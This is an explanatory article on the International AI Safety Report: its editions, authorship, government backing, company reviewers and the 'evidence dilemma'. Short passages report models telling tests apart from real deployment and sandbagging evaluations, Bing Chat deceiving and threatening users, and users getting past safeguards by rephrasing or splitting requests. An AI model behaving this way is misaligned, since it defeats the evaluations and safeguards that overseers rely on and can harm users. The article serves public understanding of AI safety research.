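# The International AI Safety Report and how developers and regulators use it

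## What the report is and which editions exist

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and is best known through chatbots such as ChatGPT. The UK government commissioned it after an international summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts. An interim report came out in 2024. Two full editions have followed so far, in 2025 and 2026, with two short "key updates" between the two editions.

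Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest edition mainly for policymakers, few of whom have time to read the research literature on AI. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, also includes researchers, industry and civil society among the intended readers. The report evaluates and synthesizes studies published by others, though the 2026 edition also draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

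*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) organised the evidence around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to mitigate those risks. The 2026 edition has a chapter for each question and broadens the first and third. The first now includes how capabilities might change. The third now includes how well the various approaches work, and its chapter covers what companies and public institutions do as well as technical methods.

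In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. They cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. They also find that safeguards have improved, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. These findings describe the field before December 2025, and capabilities have changed a good deal since.

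The definition of general-purpose AI covers more than chatbots. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) distinguishes an AI model, the trained mathematical core (such as GPT-4), from an AI system, the usable product around it (such as the ChatGPT app). A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform many different tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies because researchers can put it to many uses within biology. The definition excludes "narrow" AI, which does one job or a few similar ones, for instance in banking or advertising. General-purpose AI is also a much weaker concept than "artificial general intelligence", a possible future system that would match or surpass people on almost all cognitive tasks.

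### The mandate from Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where government representatives met leaders from business, universities and civil society. The nations present, together with the EU and the UN, agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. In their joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, governments wrote that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, and named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. They also acknowledged broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy.

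*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that the nations at Bletchley mandated the series. "Mandated" is fair in the sense that the governments gave political backing to a review of evidence, but they did not bind themselves to act on its findings.

The report starts with science rather than rules mostly because the experts agreed on so little. When the interim report came out six months after the summit, its contributors disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. They also disagreed about how plausible it was that society might lose control of AI systems, and when that might happen. Bengio traced much of the dispute over risks to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit them, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will grow. Two governments with different expectations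 will tend to misunderstand each other in a negotiation, because each is proposing rules for a different future.

The ministers who introduced the early editions gave similar reasons. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote that no one country could tackle the challenge alone and hoped for "a valuable input for the challenging policy choices that lie ahead". Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, expected "vital groundwork for global collaboration". In January 2025 the British and French ministers Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz called the first full edition "a global reference point". These forewords show what the sponsors wanted from the Report, but they are not evidence that it achieved any of this. Bengio and colleagues give the rationale most plainly, writing that governments began the work because a clear understanding of the risks lets institutions act in proportion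 to how severe and likely those risks are.

### The editions

The 2026 edition is the second International AI Safety Report, although it is the third book-length publication in the series. The interim report of May 2024 was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The January 2025 edition took the present name, kept the old one as a subtitle, and counts as the first International AI Safety Report.

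Each of these three reports came out in time for one of the summits that followed Bletchley. The report's Office of the Chair announced in a press release of 3 February 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, that the findings would inform discussions at the summit in India later that month.

The key updates exist because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update*. That update appeared on 15 October 2025 (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Six weeks later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

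| Edition | Date | Summit served | Experts | Length | Scope | Evidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 75 | 90 pages before the references | General-purpose AI: capabilities, assessment methods, risks, technical mitigation | Written in the six months after Bletchley |
| 2025 edition | January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 96 | 229 pages before the references | General-purpose AI: capabilities, a broad range of risks, technical risk management | 5 December 2024, plus a later note by the chair |
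| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | None (between summits) | 18 writers and 23 senior advisers | Short update | New capabilities and what they imply for several risks | Some figures as of August 2025 |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None (between summits) | 13 writers and 23 senior advisers | 27 pages with references | Technical safeguards and risk management | Cites papers from as late as October 2025 |
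| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Over 100 | 156 pages before the references | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of capabilities, and their management | Evidence published before December 2025 |

The expert totals for the interim report and the full editions include the nominated panel, but those for the key updates count only the writers and senior advisers on the contributor lists, not the chair or the panel. The last column gives a cut-off for the two full editions and the nearest equivalent for the other three publications.

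Anyone who cites the Report on biological weapons needs to name the year, because its findings on the subject have changed considerably between editions. In May 2024 Bengio reported that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI systems helped anyone obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. By January 2025, an AI system in new experiments had sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company had raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers had released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, though it remained hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold novices back.

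There appears to be no edition or key update later than February 2026. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November 2025 publication as the second of two. On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, released a separate preliminary report under its own mandate, which could easily be mistaken for a third edition. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's report covers seven domains, which extend to education, agriculture and child safety.

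### Bodies and terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples. There are few others, partly because of cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Many of these companies publish a *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, a plan for identifying and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks typically contain "if-then" commitments, in which the company names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level, the *capability threshold*. The safeguards can include tighter security, controls on who may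 use the model and for what, and real-time monitoring. The Second Key Update reports that the number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

To choose a threshold, a company first needs a *threat model*, a structured account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would make a difference. If the concern is a person without laboratory training who wants to spread a disease, the company would break the project into stages (choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, growing it, releasing it) and consider at each stage whether a chatbot offers more help than a search engine or a textbook. This extra help is called *uplift*. A model that writes better instructions adds little if the person already has good ones but cannot get the materials,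 though a model might add a lot if the obstacle is troubleshooting failed experiments.

A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI or studies its risks. The UK founded the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models and also helps produce the Report by running its secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

The *EU AI Office*, part of the European Commission, supervises how companies follow the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Juha Heikkilä, the EU's member of the expert panel for the Report's 2025 edition, came from the Office.

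### Why the Report recommends no policies

The writers make no policy recommendations in any edition, though their phrasing of this rule has loosened slightly over time. In 2024 Bengio declined to comment on which policy options would be appropriate responses to the risks. The 2025 edition "does not recommend specific policies", and the 2026 edition makes no "specific policy recommendations". The expert panel doesn't endorse any regulatory approach either.

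The interim report gives the argument for the rule. Policymakers must decide how to balance the opportunities of AI against its risks, and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Studies can inform these decisions but can't settle them, because the decisions also depend on what a society values and what it is willing to give up. The headline of Transformer's interview with the chair, Yoshua Bengio, for the launch of the 2026 edition quotes him making a similar point: "The ball is in policymakers' hands".

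The line between describing and recommending is not always clear, though. In the 2025 edition, Bengio discusses methods that "regulators can require" and lists how to choose sensible risk thresholds for triggering mitigations among the questions on which researchers most want progress. Someone who doubts that thresholds are the right tool might fairly object that this wording assumes their use. The scope also skews the picture, because the 2025 edition leaves out most benefits of AI. Bengio warns there that policymaking has to consider both risks and benefits, so a minister who treated the report as a complete weighing of the two would be misreading it.

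The report can narrow disagreements about policy. Suppose two officials disagree about whether the law should require safety tests before a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in real use. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. The first official can take this as a reason for stricter tests by outsiders, while the second can reply that the law would then require tests that do not work well. The finding does not settle the argument, but neither official can still claim that a good test result proves a model safe, and both can see that better tests would change the argument. They would then be left to dispute how much risk to accept and who should bear the cost, questions that elected governments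 have a better claim to decide than scientists do.

A shared reference can also record where experts disagree. The interim report includes a page headed "Differing views", and the contributors to the 2025 edition say they still disagree on questions both minor and major. An official can check whether a claim is contested before relying on it, though this only helps if both sides of the argument trust the people who wrote the summary.

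## Who writes the report and what government backing means

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document on principles and procedures, gives the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, final authority over the Report's scope, choice of writers and content, "including wording in the final version". Governments nominate advisers, who read drafts and send comments but have no vote.

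The government wrote these rules only for the first report (the interim and 2025 editions) and intended to review them before any later one. There is little sign that it did. When officials last updated the public notice about Bengio's commission, in July 2025, the only change they recorded was a new list of panel members. The process that the 2026 edition describes at the front fits the old rules, so they are probably still the best guide to how the work is done.

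### From commission to publication

After the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned Bengio to lead the work and set up a secretariat to support him. The UK government (2025) said in January that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep running the secretariat until they found the Report a long-term international home. They had not found one by the 2026 edition. Nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila did the administrative work for that edition.

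Planning for that edition began in February 2025, within weeks of the previous one. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the 2025 edition, advised Bengio until July. The new lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities, research institutes or policy organisations, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer.

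The writers sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject. They then prepared a consolidated draft for the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations. The writers and the Chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

Under the 2024 rules, a panel member who thinks a passage on cyberattacks overstates the evidence can raise this at a panel meeting. Bengio chairs the panel, which should meet at least twice for each report. The secretariat collates the member's comment with the others and coordinates any edits. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides. When the member receives the near-final version, she can ask for a footnote or an appendix that notes her differing view, but she cannot have the passage removed.

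| Group in the 2026 edition | Size | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Decides the scope, the writers and the final wording |
| Lead writers, chapter leads, core writers, writing group | 33 | Draft the text and decide with the Chair which comments to use |
| Secretariat | 14 | Collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits, advises the Chair |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 countries and 3 organisations | Comments; under the 2024 rules, may have a differing view noted |
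| Senior advisers | 24 | Comment and advise |
| Outside subject specialists | Not stated | Comment on early drafts |
| Company and civil society reviewers | 18 and 30 organisations | Comment on the consolidated draft |

The senior advisers disagree on many points. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many such forecasts. Their disagreement gives some protection against a one-sided draft, although they, like the panel, can only advise.

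The UK's roles overlap more than the table suggests. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose chief scientific adviser was the British nominee on the panel in July 2025. The Crown owns the report's copyright. The institute also tests models, so its staff help to manage a review of a field in which they produce evidence. Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence", and he had used the same words in 2024. He is well placed to know whether the government kept to this, but it also appointed him, and someone who distrusts the UK's role has only his statement as evidence.

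The rules give the chair so much authority that it matters who holds the post. Bengio has chaired every edition so far and, as Xinhua noted, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. A government that thinks his judgement is poor has few ways to correct for it in either the report or the panel's work.

### Who sits on the panel

Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person to the panel, and so could the EU and the UN. The OECD joined between the interim report and the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists 29 nations and three organisations, each with one representative.

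| Type of nominating body | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countries in Europe (9) | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom |
| Countries in Asia and the Pacific (9) | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Countries in the Middle East, including Türkiye (4) | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
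| Countries in the Americas (4) | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico |
| Countries in Africa (3) | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| International organisations (3) | The European Union, the OECD, the United Nations |

Governments have nominated people with very different jobs to Bengio's panel. On the July 2025 list, Kenya's nominee was a deputy director in its technology ministry and Canada's was the national chief science advisor. Brazil, China and India each nominated a professor, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Australia's seat was empty at the time, and Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, filled it during work on the 2026 edition. A comment from a professor in São Paulo does not commit the Brazilian government to anything and may not even reflect its views.

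The Report now describes the panel's job more narrowly than it did at first. In the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" as well as for commenting on the full draft. Since the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio and his co-writers have said that the panel "provided technical feedback only". It's hard to tell whether the panel now does less or the writers wanted to prevent a misunderstanding. Members' one task outside the drafting is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. This gives each government a link to the Report but doesn't oblige the government to agree with the findings.

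The author list of the 2026 edition has 92 names, including panel members, whose role was to comment on the findings rather than write them. They include Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science advisor, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Someone who sees only the citation might wrongly conclude that Nemer and Zeng co-wrote the findings on cyberattacks.

### What "backed by 30 countries" means

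For the 2026 launch, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that the Report was backed by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and organisations. The exact total is 32, made up of 29 countries and three organisations. It is easy to shorten this to "backed by 30 countries", but that gets the number of countries slightly wrong and presents the panel's support as the support of governments.

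Official and press accounts have overstated the report's international backing or treated it as the UK government's own work. In 2024 the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* announced the interim report as research "supported by over 30 nations", although only 30 had nominated anyone. TIME's *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials and the Business of Pharma*, a newsletter from the day of the 2026 launch, described the Report as "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations", but the 2024 procedure has no step at which governments sign. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report". The UK commissioned and published it, but British officials did not decide its findings.

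A headline can also make findings look like advice. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations, correctly described the commission and the panel in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But that title could lead readers to expect a list of government-approved policies, and the Report doesn't list policies or have government approval.

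Each edition opens with a disclaimer about whose views it represents. The interim report, the 2025 edition and the First Key Update state that the text "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any particular contributor or the supporting governments, even though the Chair had approved every word. The Second Key Update uses "does not necessarily represent" instead, as does the 2026 edition. A government may therefore agree with the Report, but its place on the panel doesn't show that it does.

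Bengio keeps his roles as Chair and researcher separate. Speaking as a researcher, he told Transformer in February 2026 that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, much as they had with nuclear risks. A minister who quotes that remark is quoting a distinguished scientist's opinion, which no panel or reviewer has checked.

A country backs the Report by nominating a panel member, contributing that person's time and allowing the Report to print the country's name. UK ministers have also contributed to the forewords every time, joined by ministers from South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. This support shows political interest and helps to explain why officials in other countries read the Report, but it doesn't mean that any government has approved a finding. An official could accurately describe the 2026 edition as a review by independent experts,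 with comments from a panel nominated by 29 countries and three international organisations.

### The absence of the United States

The 2025 panel had the same 29 countries plus the United States, which nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce for both the interim report and the 2025 edition.

TIME reported on the day of the 2026 launch that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the new edition. Bengio confirmed this and said US officials had commented on earlier versions before declining to back the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and the administration does not seem to have given an official explanation since.

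In July 2025, six months after a new administration took office, the United States still had a seat on the panel, held by a new representative, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The two key updates, in October and November, still gave the number of countries as 30. The United States therefore seems to have withdrawn between the end of November 2025 and the beginning of February 2026.

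The two remaining plausible explanations are that US officials disliked something in the text or that they were avoiding international commitments in general. The second would fit with the country leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. US officials commented on drafts, so someone in Washington engaged with the content at some stage, but that doesn't show the content was the problem. Without a statement from the administration, the US absence isn't good evidence that it rejected any particular finding.

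The lack of US backing had little scientific effect. Writers from Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT worked on the 2026 edition, and most of the large American developers reviewed it. The diplomatic effect may be larger, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. If another government relies on the Report in talks with Washington, US officials can truthfully reply that their country does not back it.

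### The comparison with the climate panel

People often compare the Report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The UK government encouraged the comparison in February 2024, when it announced the Report's guiding principles and described them as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC".

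Like the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report reviews published research instead of presenting new research, draws on outside experts' comments on drafts, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The two processes differ mainly in the last step. IPCC scientists write long chapters and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line at a meeting, with the scientists present to check each change against the chapters. The delegates work by consensus, so a single determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line review.

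If governments had to approve the report line by line, they might seek changes to the 2026 finding that some companies' tests could not rule out their AI models giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A government that is home to such a company might want the sentence to emphasise how uncertain the tests are. Another might want it to say that only a few companies in rich countries can run such tests. The delegates would probably agree on a duller, more cautious sentence, but every government in the room would have accepted it, and none could easily dismiss it a year later as the opinion of academics.

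The Report lacks this kind of ownership, but it can be produced and updated faster. An IPCC assessment cycle takes more than five years, while two full editions and two key updates of the Report came out within 13 months. Shortly after the writers had finished the January 2025 edition, OpenAI published early test results for a model called o3 that were much stronger than those of earlier systems. Bengio added a note under his own name, admitting that he was among the experts who had thought one of these results was out of reach. He also covered R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. Under the IPCC's procedure, governments would have had to agree again before a change like this could be made to the summary.

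Because the writers were independent, they also kept full control of the content when the United States withdrew, and it could only decline to have its name on the Report. Under a consensus rule, an administration that disliked the text could have blocked it or bargained over it. But the same arrangement made it easy for the United States to leave, because it had never accepted any sentence of an earlier edition and so had nothing to take back.

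The Report's choice not to have governments negotiate and approve its summary looks right for a subject in which the facts can change within months. A negotiated summary that described AI systems as they were five years ago would be of little use to governments, even if they all supported it. But calling the Report "the IPCC for AI" overstates its standing, because much of the IPCC's political weight comes from governments' approval of its summaries. An official can use the Report to find out what a broad group of experts thinks, but it is much less useful for holding another government to a shared premise.

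### How the Report records disagreement

Because the report is independent, critics of a passage cannot block it, so the treatment of dissent matters more. Under the 2024 rules, the writers should state where experts agree, and where and why the wider field does not, and panel members who still object to the near-final version can have their view noted.

The interim report's summary describes experts' disagreement over the pace of progress. Bengio reported there that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely". The report's page of differing views comes at the end, after a note by the Chair.

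The 2025 edition has no such page. The contributors state jointly that they still disagree, and the British and French ministers name the trajectory of AI as a point of dispute in their foreword. Readers can see that there is a dispute but learn less about who holds which view.

By 2026 the writers judged that experts had largely converged on the core findings, though some questions still divided them. The writers use scenarios to address the pace of progress. According to Bengio and colleagues, progress up to 2030 could slow down if data or energy run short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. These scenarios are more useful to a planner than a count of opinions, because they give a reason for each outcome and so suggest what to watch. But they don't show how many experts lean towards each outcome, which a planner would also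 want to know.

The key updates describe disputes among researchers in a way that policymakers can follow without knowing the people involved. In October 2025, for instance, Bengio and his colleagues described a debate over whether newer models really reason or only match patterns in a sophisticated way. Despite the olympiad results, one study found that these models fail above a certain level of complexity even with enough computing power, and another found that their scores could fall by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. They left open whether these flaws would limit the models' practical use.

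Disagreement on the panel is much harder to see. A member who objects may decide that a footnote isn't worth the trouble, or a government may leave the panel. The front matter and table of contents of the 2026 edition show no specific objections from US officials, if they had any. The lack of recorded dissent in an edition is therefore weak evidence that the panel was unanimous.

### Companies as reviewers

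The interim report acknowledges no company as a reviewer. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, and 18 reviewed the 2026 draft. Eleven of those 18 build their own general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, G42, Google DeepMind, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The others are Advai, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn and Qhala.

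OpenAI is listed as a reviewer of the 2026 edition but not of the 2025 edition. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 draft, but no Chinese company is listed for 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is on neither list.

These companies have a conflict of interest because they are commenting on an assessment of their own products. The 2026 edition covers how well their safeguards work, how far they take their voluntary commitments into account and how criminals use their models. A developer has a commercial reason to ask for softer wording or an extra caveat, and its staff can argue for the change in technical detail that an academic writer may find hard to answer. A small charity that thinks the same passage is too soft will struggle to match that effort.

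It still makes sense to ask the companies, because they know things about their systems that outsiders do not and can catch factual errors before publication. The Report's defenders can answer the objection by pointing out that the writers have full discretion over the content. OpenAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, can both comment on the same draft, but neither can insist on a change. The writers also publish the names of the companies and mark company-linked sources in the references. When Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, went to work for Meta, the interim report and the 2025 edition noted that she had contributed before taking the job.

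These safeguards cover the formal review better than the informal one. Bengio and colleagues also thank about 70 informal reviewers by name, without giving their employers. One of them is James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The 2024 rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, and listing the reviewers' affiliations would have been an easy way to provide it.

Some of the 30 organisations on the civil society list do not provide a fully independent check on the report. One is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five others employ people who wrote parts of the 2026 edition: SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. This overlap is common in a small field, and the writers' colleagues may well be tough critics.

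The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the design of the UN's panel, recommended a more formal arrangement. A standing industry council would include small firms and companies that use AI as well as large developers, and a second council would represent civil society. The proposal would also have let up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. The Report is stricter about who can write it, at least towards frontier developers, since none of them employs any of its writers. But it has no standing body that guarantees smaller firms a chance to give their views.

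The bigger gap is that outsiders can't see what changes the companies asked for. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so readers can trace how a sentence changed and who wanted the change. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives only its reviewers' names. The companies may have made very few self-serving requests, and the writers may have rejected them all, but readers can't check either.

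## The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to decide what to do about a risk from AI before anyone knows how serious it is. If they act early, they may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but people may be harmed while they wait for better evidence. The Report calls this the *evidence dilemma*, and Bengio presents the whole 2026 edition as an aid to officials who face it.

### How the wording changed

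The term "evidence dilemma" seems to date from January 2025. Bengio had already written in the opening pages of the interim report that capabilities were advancing rapidly, that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science", and that experts disagreed about how likely the gravest risks were. But he did not weigh the downsides of acting too early against those of waiting too long there, and that trade-off is what makes the uncertainty a dilemma.

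The 2025 edition both describes the trade-off and names it the evidence dilemma. Bengio attributed the problem to the speed and unpredictability of progress, which can make a risk appear suddenly. His example was students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for a full year of data before changing its coursework would have given unreliable marks for that year. The faster a risk emerges, the less people can do by reacting to it and the more they gain by preparing. But while the evidence is incomplete, officials can't know whether the risk will emerge or already has.

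The two full editions describe the risks of acting early and of waiting differently. The 2025 edition said that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible". In the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful" and that policymakers could entrench them, while waiting could leave society "vulnerable". The later wording makes acting early sound more dangerous and waiting slightly less so. The change may only be editorial, but an opponent of new rules would find the 2026 wording easier to quote.

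The report has also changed its explanation of the dilemma, with less emphasis on sudden leaps in capability and more on evidence that is slow to emerge and hard to assess. The new explanation is more useful to governments, which can probably do more about slow evidence than about sudden leaps. It is also why the 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks, where there is the least scientific evidence. The UN Panel used similar wording in July 2026.

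### Collingridge's version

The problem is much older than general-purpose AI. David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his version. Early on, when society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that knowledge comes late because a technology's effects show only once people have built products from it, deployed them widely and come to depend on them.

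Collingridge worried that society would become locked into a technology, whereas the 2026 report warns about entrenching bad policies. Both can happen with AI. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone can then use to run the model) cannot recall them, so a government that discovers a danger a year later can't have the model withdrawn, which would have been the simplest remedy. But a law that requires a worthless test can also stay in force, because companies will have hired people to run the test and governments will have hired officials to check it.

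Genus and Stirling think that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. According to them, he also proposed several ways to keep technology under control despite the dilemma. Societies could make decisions they can correct later, keep several technical options open, and prefer many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. General-purpose AI has mostly developed in the opposite direction, with a few very expensive models used in a great many products.

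### What produces the dilemma

The 2026 edition lists ten challenges that make the risks of general-purpose AI hard to manage, and sorts them into four categories. A summary box in the same chapter attributes the evidence dilemma to all ten. The main text more precisely attributes it to gaps in science and in access to information, and says that market failures and weak institutions make it worse because they persist even when good evidence is available.

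| Category | Challenges | Part in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific understanding | Training goals only partly match what developers want; nobody can reliably explain a model's outputs; the evaluation gap | The evidence does not exist yet |
| Information asymmetries | Developers disclose little about training data; high costs and limited access keep outsiders from checking their work | The evidence exists, but officials lack it |
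| Market failures | Competition rewards speed over safety; liability for harm is unclear | Companies have weak reasons to act on the evidence |
| Institutional design and coordination | AI develops faster than governments make law; many products rely on a few models; harms cross borders | Governments struggle to act on the evidence |

The scientific gaps begin with training. A developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text but want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, and these aims only partly overlap. The developer then adds safeguards, but they may fail on inputs unlike those used in safety training, such as a harmful request in a language that was rare in the training data. Researchers cannot easily find the fault by inspecting the model, because it spreads what it has learned across billions or trillions of numbers. In older safety-critical industries, a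 system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability before anyone may use it. Bengio reports that computer scientists cannot yet show that an AI system meets such a standard for any specific harmful behaviour.

Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat is a good example of information asymmetry. Soon after the company announced this AI search assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive and even threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Nobody came to serious harm, but other developers and regulators lost the chance to learn which technical choices had led to the behaviour.

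Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protecting their intellectual property and keeping their models secure, but the missing information can matter a great deal. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, and an outsider who can't see the data can't tell whether a developer has done this. Few outsiders could repeat the training to find out. Bengio estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers also use internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so even a well-funded university may be studying risks that are already out of date.

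AI tools that make fake sexual images of real people are the clearest example of a market failure. The harm falls on the victim rather than on the company that built the tool or the person who used it, so the tool's price leaves out much of that harm. A victim who sues may have to work out whether the fault lies with the developer of the model, the company that built an app on it, or the user. Developers who want to be careful also face competitors who may not be. The 2025 edition cites an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, against a few cents for answering one query. With costs like these, the company with the best model can serve a very large market, so developers have a strong reason to finish first and to save time on testing.

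Institutions have trouble keeping up with AI development even when they want to act. For example, some rules impose stricter duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which is the amount of calculation used to build or run a model. This was a reasonable way to identify the most capable models when progress came mostly from larger training runs. Developers have since learned to improve a model's answers by using more compute each time someone uses it, so a model can become more capable without crossing the training threshold.

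Reliance on a few models increases the potential harm, since one flaw can affect hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. A government may also find that the faulty model's developer is abroad. According to a count that Bengio reproduces, the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China produced 24.2%. International coordination would help, but it requires long negotiations and limits each country's freedom to experiment with its own rules.

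### The evaluation gap

Of the ten challenges, the evaluation gap most undermines the plan of waiting for evidence, because tests before release are the main evidence a company or regulator can have in time. Bengio gives three main reasons why those tests are a poor guide to real use.

Some tests do not measure what their designers intended. A model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, without the skill being tested. The questions may also have been in its training data, and most developers do not track or disclose this. Tests for dangerous skills are also difficult because the tester may have to ask the model to carry out part of a dangerous task, such as a step in developing a weapon. In experiments, models have also performed below their ability on evaluations, which researchers call "sandbagging".

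Even a sound test may reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. In one study that Bengio describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals, so a company that looked only at the scores would have missed the problem. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

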